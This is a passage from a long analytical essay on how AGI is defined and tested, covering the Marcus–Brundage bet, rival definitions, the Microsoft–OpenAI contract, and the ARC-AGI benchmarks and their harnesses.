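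A panel that both men accept will have broad discretion to judge the results. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the two men narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields, all of which the system must get right. The papers rely only on mathematics that is already in formal libraries or close to it.

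The panel has not announced a verdict on any task. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. This was before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, and his assessment now looks too strict.

The proof task is the closest to done. Astra formalised OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution, and Alpöge and Claude produced their Riemann proof in Lean. A system that can do this could probably handle 20 ordinary papers. But the bet requires 20 out of 20 within a budget, and two exceptional cases don't establish that a system can do that.

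Astra can arguably do the video-game task too. According to AGI Society, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But these levels are small puzzle worlds, and "almost any new video game" covers much more. Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. That test doesn't directly measure the coding task, but the score gives little reason to think Astra would do it reliably.

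Scientific discovery is the hardest task to judge. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and the task also specifies "with little or no human involvement". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded in late November that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Marcus thinks Claude could not have proved Riemann without Alpöge. The Navier–Stokes solution built on an approach by two human mathematicians, and Aaronson puts its computing cost at $15 million or more, about fifteen times the suggested limit. Marcus can fairly invoke these conditions because he and Brundage published them two years earlier, but they will support his case less as models need less human help.

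Success on the remaining six tasks depends on the meaning of words such as "reliably" and "engaging", or on what the judges think deserves a Pulitzer. Even if the panel accepted proofs, games and discovery tomorrow, Brundage would have a year left to get five of the other seven tasks, which are those six and the coding task.

Bets like this sometimes end an argument. In March 2025, Litt, the mathematician who had questioned the proof task, bet against AI's ability to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

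### Whether Marcus has moved

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says he has not changed his standard for AGI. He repeats his May 2023 definition, which requires AGI to be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human mind. He reports that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term "AGI", agreed to the definition at the time.

The definition hasn't changed, but the test has. In a public challenge to Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) put up $100,000 and required a system to complete at least three of five tasks. Fortune (2022) listed these as films, novels, bug-free code, mathematical proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The first four reappear in the 2024 bet, which has ten tasks. A system that could do only those four would have passed in 2022 but would score four out of ten under the later terms.

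The consultancy Forrester makes a similar point in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which accuses Marcus of pushing the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. The bet's scoring supports this, because someone who could do every ordinary and expert task on the list would score six and fail. To pass, a system needs to achieve at least two of the four feats that hardly any human could manage. It would be absurd to require this for human-level generality, but Marcus and Brundage only called it strong evidence. Passing a test can be convincing even if the test is harder than it needs to be.

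The timing also counts in Marcus's favour. By his account, no machine had done any of the tasks when he and Brundage agreed the terms, so he wasn't changing the standard to avoid losing. They took the tasks from two earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. The second may go back to Marcus's open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, whose title already referred to a higher standard. But he can't use the bet to show that AGI in his 2022 sense hasn't arrived. For that, the panel would have to judge the 2022 list.

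### Lowering the standard

People who want to announce success are tempted to lower the standard instead. Marcus cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI considered defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, and says the iPhone met that definition long ago. Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang said AGI already existed. According to R&D World, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

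The conditions for raising a standard apply equally here. Almost no human has built a billion-dollar app, so Huang's test would exclude nearly everyone who is generally intelligent. An AI could also pass it largely by luck, because if enough agents release enough apps, one may catch on by chance. Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

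Publishing a standard early stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the result, but the standard can still be too low. Forrester, which sells research on AI, defined AGI in August 2025 as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. In September 2026 it declared that Astra had reached the first of four stages, "competent" AGI. But it had already described that stage as acting effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could meet this description without being general or autonomous, both of which Forrester's definition required.

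## Definitions of AGI and what each says of today's systems

Forrester could declare Astra a "competent" AGI because Forrester wrote the definition. Other definitions vary so widely that some would count the first large language models as AGI, while others would exclude Astra because it still lacks abilities that any temporary office worker has.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

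Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. In 2001, according to Huxiu, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. They ruled out "artificial intelligence" because people were already using it for spam filters. They also rejected "real AI", and nobody much liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the term first, and Legg remembers that they asked him who he was.

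Gubrud's standard is demanding because it covers factories and armies as well as offices. Claude and Astra can reason with general knowledge, but neither could do every factory job that now needs a thinking person, such as finding out why a pump leaks and then fixing it. That alone means the systems of late 2026 don't meet his definition, even though there is no agreed way to compare a model's complexity with a brain's.

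### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". As Huxiu points out, this definition measures output and doesn't require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thought.

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs or wages. A town might have 60 care workers and 40 engineers, with each engineer earning three times as much as a care worker. A machine that outperforms every engineer but no care worker could do 40 percent of the town's jobs, which account for two thirds of its wages. It would be AGI only if "most" refers to wages. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, or how long a system must work alone to be "highly autonomous".

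Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody could ever test whether a system meets this definition, because the evaluator would have to keep adding tasks. That seems too strong, since an evaluator could sample work, much as statisticians measure inflation without pricing everything in the shops. OpenAI has built a test of economically valuable work, GDPval. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that GDPval was missing from Astra's launch materials.

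On the published evidence, Astra doesn't meet the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI. Its score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench leaves a lot of professional work undone, and a great deal of valuable work is physical. OpenAI didn't publish a score for every test, but a missing score doesn't show that Astra did badly.

Looser versions of the definition also circulate. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public standard as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Under this version, a system only has to match humans, and plumbing and most nursing no longer count. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives another of OpenAI's wordings, systems that are generally smarter than humans, which doesn't mention work. Someone who switches from the charter's definition to one of these has lowered the standard, perhaps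 without noticing.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance and separately classifies them as narrow or general, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. It defines a general system as one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The lowest of their five performance levels, "emerging", describes a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, Deep Blue was at the virtuoso level in a narrow domain, and the chatbots of 2023 were at the emerging level across a general range of tasks. The researchers thought "competent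 AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they did not think any public system had reached it.

Astra is hard to place on this scale, which compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. Competence at bookkeeping, for example, means doing as well as the median bookkeeper. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a system completes, and a score of 41.4 percent could be above or below the median professional's, depending on how often professionals fail at the same tasks. Astra is well past competent in mathematics and probably past emerging in all areas, but the published scores don't establish that it is competent over a wide range of work. Forrester's "competent" stage is much easier to reach.

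### The ten abilities of an educated adult

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors tried to quantify how general an AI system is. They defined AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what that versatility consists of, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results, based on which scores tend to rise and fall together.

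"A Definition of AGI" lists ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten percentage points, and a system scores 100 percent if it matches an educated adult on all of them. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

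The separate scores are more informative than the total. A person who excelled at everything but forgot each day's work by the next morning would score 90 percent, yet could not keep most jobs. The total also weights every ability equally, though nobody has shown that hearing, for example, matters as much as reasoning.

Later models would surely score higher than GPT-5 did, but memory is probably still a weakness. Astra invented a notation to keep track of what it learned in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu reports that the notation did not carry over from one task to another. A harness can save notes for the model, though it is unclear whether those notes are part of its memory. Huxiu cites an argument that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made in the 1990s, that if a man always looks up addresses in a notebook he carries, the notebook does the job that memory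 does for other people. If they were right, an evaluator should give Astra some credit for its notes, even though keeping notes is a clumsy way to learn skilled work.

### The view that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Language models, like chess programs, train on one narrow task, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning a system that masters it also gains much broader abilities.

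In people, language and reasoning are at least partly separate, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such clean separation, so what people can ask of them is open-ended.

By this definition, every leading system of late 2026 is AGI, and so were its predecessors, including some that could not reliably do long multiplication. The definition distinguishes breadth of ability from level of ability, a difference that many newer uses of "AGI" blur. But a government that had promised people an income when AGI arrived would have had to start paying by 2023, when machines could do very little of its citizens' work.

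In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments) and David Danks, made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard, since no individual human is infallible or good at everything either. This argument is useful against critics who require a machine to excel at every task before they call it general.

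Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone is not enough. They cite the coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This objection has the same flaw as the student's condition about meeting up with friends, since a paralysed person couldn't make the coffee either. She could tell somebody else how to make it, however, so a fairer test would be whether the model can do that in a kitchen it sees through a camera. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that high benchmark scores don't establish flexibility in the real world, which is a stronger objection because "general" implies flexibility.

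Two of the people who popularised the term AGI also disagree with Agüera y Arcas. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less, which sets a standard for efficiency above the human level. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. But a machine that can do whatever Goertzel can do seems to fit the description of AGI.

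### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, think the search for AGI starts from the mistaken idea that human intelligence is general. Evolution made humans good at what their survival required and poor at nearly everything else. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since a cheap computer easily beats him. They argue that a definition modeled on humans therefore can't capture generality. Nor could any system meet a definition that covers every possible task, because it would have to spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks. They would rather aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important.

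Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answer that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the sliver, but "general" rarely means "unlimited". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat animals. The term does need some account of which tasks count.

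Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into mathematics. To measure an agent A, he picks tasks at random from a stated distribution μ and gives the agent a fixed budget B of computing, memory, time and tools. Its generality is its expected performance Π on those tasks:

G = E[Π(task, A; B)], for tasks from μ.

He argues that without μ, Π and B, the claim that A is AGI is undefined rather than false. Astra's average score, for example, depends heavily on μ. It would be about 92 percent if nine tasks in ten were FrontierMath problems and the tenth came from AutomationBench, but 47 percent if those proportions were reversed.

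Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Replacing one task in a hundred can move an average score by at most one percentage point, so it matters only for systems close to the threshold. Slightly rewording every task is a greater danger, because it could make a brittle system fail many of them. He also shows that no computer program could correctly certify AGI in every case, but the same is true of almost any interesting claim about what software does, and people still test software.

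*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only if AGI means performance on tasks. The claim fails under DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The charter's definition gives no clear verdict without evidence that machines are replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the verdict on learning efficiency. The definitions still disagree, even though the evidence has changed.

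### A contract that depended on the definition

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. According to Huxiu, their agreements made which technology Microsoft could use, for how long, and how the companies divided the money depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had. A declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights, and Fortune says Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make one too early.

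*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Under the original terms, OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to profit from it and had the power to certify that a system met it, and it may also have been able to revise it. In January 2025, Microsoft said publicly that its access to OpenAI's technology and its revenue sharing would continue for the rest of the contract, through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). A declaration of AGI before then would have tested whether those terms would hold.

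Under the partnership terms that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an expert panel would now certify the declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described this as taking the decision out of the sole control of OpenAI's board.

If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its access to confidential research methods as well as its revenue share. The research access would end in 2030 even without verification. Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would run until 2032 and cover even models built after AGI, so it could go on selling the products after a positive verdict. Microsoft could also try to build AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to respect limits on computing power, which OpenAI said were well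 above what leading models needed at the time.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition and the procedure hadn't changed, but two months later they dropped both. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI's payments run to their fixed end date "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026).

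The companies may have had other reasons to renegotiate, since the new deal changed much else. Still, two rich companies with good lawyers had a written definition and a panel procedure, and they chose not to test the procedure.

### September 2026

OpenAI released Astra 129 days after the April amendment. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met their definition, then closed with the line quoted in the title.

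Brockman was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In an interview before the launch, summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he thought most people would place the threshold for AGI at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares OpenAI's claim with the charter's definition, a comparison Brockman had avoided. Not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that AGI was an extremely vague term and, as Huxiu reports, nearly called it irrelevant marketing.

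techtrenches.dev, a technology blog, infers from the timing that money decides how OpenAI uses the word. The timing does fit. Before April, a claim of AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars, and by September it cost nothing. But Astra was also a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had released before April, so an honest enthusiast might have made the same announcement on the same day.

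Jensen Huang followed on 6 September with a post saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, that AGI had arrived, and that 400,000 more chips were coming. It was the second time that year he had announced AGI's arrival. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that in late August he had told investors the milestone was senseless, because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A system that is general only for certain tasks doesn't meet any of the definitions above.

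A few days earlier, Elon Musk had at least made a prediction that people could check. He said that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work by itself, meaning every task that doesn't require physically changing the world.

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it can originate something its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it. It passes Nils Nilsson's employment test if it can do the jobs people get paid for. Other tests involve robots, as the coffee test does, or enrolling as a student.

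The comparison had many gaps. For conversation and the Lovelace test, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Astra had results in mathematics, science, browsing and computer use, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Nobody had directly tested it on several other abilities that researchers had proposed. The record supported the claim that Astra was unusually broad, but concluding that AGI had arrived would first require choosing among the tests.

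### Why nobody agrees

Hanna and Bender think the term "AGI" is empty and that its vagueness helps the people who sell AI. They mention that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no short definition, and that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" The only precise definition they find is the leaked one that required $100 billion in profit. They worry about the political effects of AGI promises, which helped justify public support for data centres and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. They advise readers to ask which social problems anyone who talks about AGI wants to cover up.

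Huang's post illustrates Hanna and Bender's argument well, but a word can have a clear meaning even when the speaker has an interest in using it. The definition in OpenAI's charter is specific enough to count against OpenAI's own best-known claim, and GPT-5 got zero for memory under the ten-ability score. Hanna and Bender also wrote in 2025 that AGI did not refer to any particular imminent technology, and they treated the idea of AI doing science autonomously as part of the myth. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs make their view of autonomous science look much weaker, even though mathematicians still supplied some of the direction.

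Another explanation comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in the 1950s that people will never stop disagreeing about certain concepts, such as art and democracy. Calling something art is partly praise, and people can reasonably disagree about which components of the concept matter most. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that "intelligence" is similar, and predicts that more evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument by itself. Marcus's reaction to the Riemann proof fits this prediction, because he accepted the proof but still compared Claude to Deep Blue.

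General intelligence doesn't fully fit Gallie's account, which also requires the rivals to share an example they all accept, as painters of opposing schools might all admire Rembrandt. The obvious example of general intelligence is a human being, but Goldfeder and colleagues reject even that. And people who will never agree on a definition can still agree on a test, as Marcus and Brundage did when they settled on ten tasks without having to settle what intelligence is.

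Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more cheerful explanation. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for someone driving from New York. She can set off without deciding what she means by "the Bay Area". The name becomes too vague only when she gets close and has to choose between Oakland and San Jose, which are about 40 miles apart. Similarly, "AGI" was precise enough for researchers in 2001, when machines were far from meeting any definition of it. People argue about the term in 2026 because machines have met some definitions and not others.

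This explains the timing of the dispute better than the other two explanations do, and it can be tested. If machines meet both the charter's definition and Gubrud's within a few years, the gap between the definitions will look small compared with the decades since Turing. The explanation will look wrong if machines take another half-century to master physical work, because the definitions will have been far apart all along. Either way, AGI is now close enough that people should specify which capabilities they mean, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra does by splitting AGI into separate milestones. A government that has promised to pay people when AGI arrives needs an even more precise definition.

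## Tests that are replaced once machines pass them

Researchers usually replace a test soon after machines do well on it. If a government tried to avoid the argument over definitions by promising to pay people once a machine passed a particular test, it would have to decide whether the old test or the new one counted. In the ARC-AGI series, for example, the best systems have come close to the maximum score on three versions since late 2024. The series' designer, the AI researcher François Chollet, has said what would have to happen for it to end.

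### Chollet's rule

In 2019 Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred. By this definition the first is more intelligent, unless she had already spent years playing a nearly identical game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn anything a human can, just as efficiently.

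His stopping rule dates from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version of the test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" has become "simply impossible".

This rule concerns what people can devise, so passing any one test can't satisfy it. It also means that a new version of the test doesn't change the standard, as long as ordinary people still find the tasks easy. Each version is another attempt to show that a gap remains. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap "definitionally a moving target", which is slightly misleading, because the gap shrinks while the standard of having no gap stays the same.

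It is harder to tell when Chollet's rule has been met. One easy task that AI fails shows that AGI hasn't arrived, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Chollet didn't specify how long people must search, what share of people must be able to do a task for it to count as easy, or whether physical tasks count. If they do, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is probably an easy task that AI still fails, which would show that AGI hasn't arrived.

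### The first two versions

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge beyond what small children have, such as how to count objects. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

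On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. o3 later scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost about $4,560 per task, while the foundation had paid people roughly $5 per task. Chollet gave two reasons for moving to a new version. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were nearing the maximum, since a combination of cheap entries to the foundation's public competition could already score 81 percent. o3 also still failed some very easy tasks, and he expected to find more of them. He predicted that o3 might score under 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95 percent without training.

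He was right about o3, which scored about 3 percent. But *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, gives the average person's score as only 60 percent. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. About nine or ten people tried each task, and the designers accepted it if at least two of them solved it within two attempts, so a task could be included even if most people failed it. Ordinary people had also found the first version harder than those two early testers did. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 percent on the first version's public evaluation tasks. People as a group can solve every task in these tests, but that doesn't make every task easy for a regular human, which is what Chollet's rule requires.

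AI overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within nine months of the test's release. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 75 percent on the public tasks, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported.

By then, the designers had another reason to change the format. They keep the private tasks secret so that nobody can memorise the answers, but the public tasks are similar enough that a model trained on many of them may have an advantage. Chollet and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They couldn't tell how much this helped, or whether anyone had intended it.

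ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now of little use for comparing the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between June and November 2026 that all scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. High scores no longer require a large company's computers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using an open model, four graphics processors and no internet connection. The winner of the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on the private tasks, compared with 24 percent for the previous year's winner.

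### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the grids with small turn-based games that players have to explore without instructions. It had announced a third version with a new format in December 2024, before it released ARC-AGI-2, so it had planned the change before models achieved high scores on ARC-AGI-2.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, none chosen for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI that needs more actions scores lower because it needed more experience to learn the same thing.

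People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, so 100 percent is not the average person's score. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of human games that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public set. In *momom2's Shortform*, an online critic objects that the designers kept games that as few as two people in ten could solve and then defined human performance as 100 percent, and that the metric doesn't show how far a machine exceeds people. According to *ARC-AGI-3 Human Baseline Now Means Median, Not Outlier*, the baseline was originally the performance of an unusually efficient person, so changing it after the launch made 100 percent easier to reach.

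The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent in spring 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, came in September. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. The foundation says this surprised it, because it had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games that AI could finish.

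Astra's efficiency within a game is only part of Chollet's definition, which also accounts for what a system knew beforehand. Before these games, Astra had far more training than any person could get through in a lifetime, and nobody has worked out how much of its success is due to that training.

Before Astra's success, Chollet had already said that a near-perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level intelligence. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a Fast Company Middle East interview from the week of the launch, he explained that learning one of these games takes five or ten minutes, while a person goes on learning for decades, and that the games are far simpler than the world. ARC-AGI-3 could therefore only show that AGI had not arrived, so a government that wanted a test to determine when to start paying people should have chosen another one.

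### One model with two scores

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness can matter so much. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately before each action. The foundation's harness discarded this reasoning after every move, leaving the model with a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of it. OpenAI's engineers let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise the record when it grew too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

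The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward any notes it wrote, while the "provider adapter" let it use OpenAI's own methods for keeping its reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 percent on the low reasoning setting to 62.7 percent on the highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent on every setting. So most of the difficulty for Astra was in retaining what it had already worked out.

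Later models show the same gap. The figures below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The harness for Claude's higher score was presumably the adapter, though the results list doesn't specify it.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
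| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model scores highest. If a government had promised to pay its citizens once an AI scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the choice would also determine whether it owed them money. A model reached that score in September with the adapter, but none has yet done so with the standard harness.

The foundation defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The first reason is good if the aim is to compare models, but the second is weaker. A chess player who forgot her reasoning after each move, and had only her score sheet and some scribbled notes, would play much worse than usual, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The human testers could remember their own thinking, so the adapter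 gives the fairer comparison with people, and Astra passed by that comparison.

### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The foundation's stated reason is that ARC-AGI-3's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its organisers also think that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and they cite the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. On this view, people are still better at coming up with the ideas.

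Whether this changes the target depends on what the foundation means by invention. People invent small things all the time. A cook who has run out of eggs finds a substitute, and children make up a game with a stick and a wall. ARC-AGI-3 tested exploration on a tiny scale, and ARC-AGI-4 could test invention the same way. If most people passed and AI failed, the test would fit Chollet's rule. The result would also be remarkable, because some of the same models can help prove famous theorems.

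If the tasks require the originality that earns someone a patent or a professorship, most people would fail them. The foundation could appeal to its definition of AGI, which covers anything a human can learn to do and so arguably includes what only a few exceptional people manage. But Chollet's rule is limited to what regular humans find easy. The definition and the rule were compatible enough for the first three versions, but they may conflict for the first time on ARC-AGI-4. In ARC Prize (2025), Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that they were not trying to set "superhuman exam questions" and wanted to draw attention to a gap in "basic human capability". A test of rare originality would be hard to reconcile with that aim, and would change the target from matching ordinary people to exceeding them.

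The timing suggests that the foundation didn't choose invention just to deny Astra its success. Chollet and colleagues had already written in January 2026 that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation belonged to science fiction. In July, just after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mentioned that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun.

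If people found ARC-AGI-4 difficult, that wouldn't show that the rule had been met, either. The designers might have run out of easy tasks, or they might only have found invention more interesting. Chollet's remark about decades of learning suggests an easy task they could still try: teaching a system an undemanding job over several weeks, as nearly everyone in work has learned one, and checking whether it remembers what it learned days earlier. The foundation could settle much of the question by publishing the share of untrained people who pass each ARC-AGI-4 task. If that share is small, the foundation should say that it is now measuring something else.

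### Tests that ordinary people can't pass

FrontierMath never had this problem, because nobody expected ordinary people to pass it. Mathematicians wrote its questions for Epoch AI, a research organisation, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. On Tier 4, the hardest set, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to Astra's 97.6 percent in September 2026. That score is so close to the maximum that the set is now of little use for comparing the best models. Replacing it wouldn't raise the standard for general intelligence, though, because a person can be generally intelligent without solving any of its questions.

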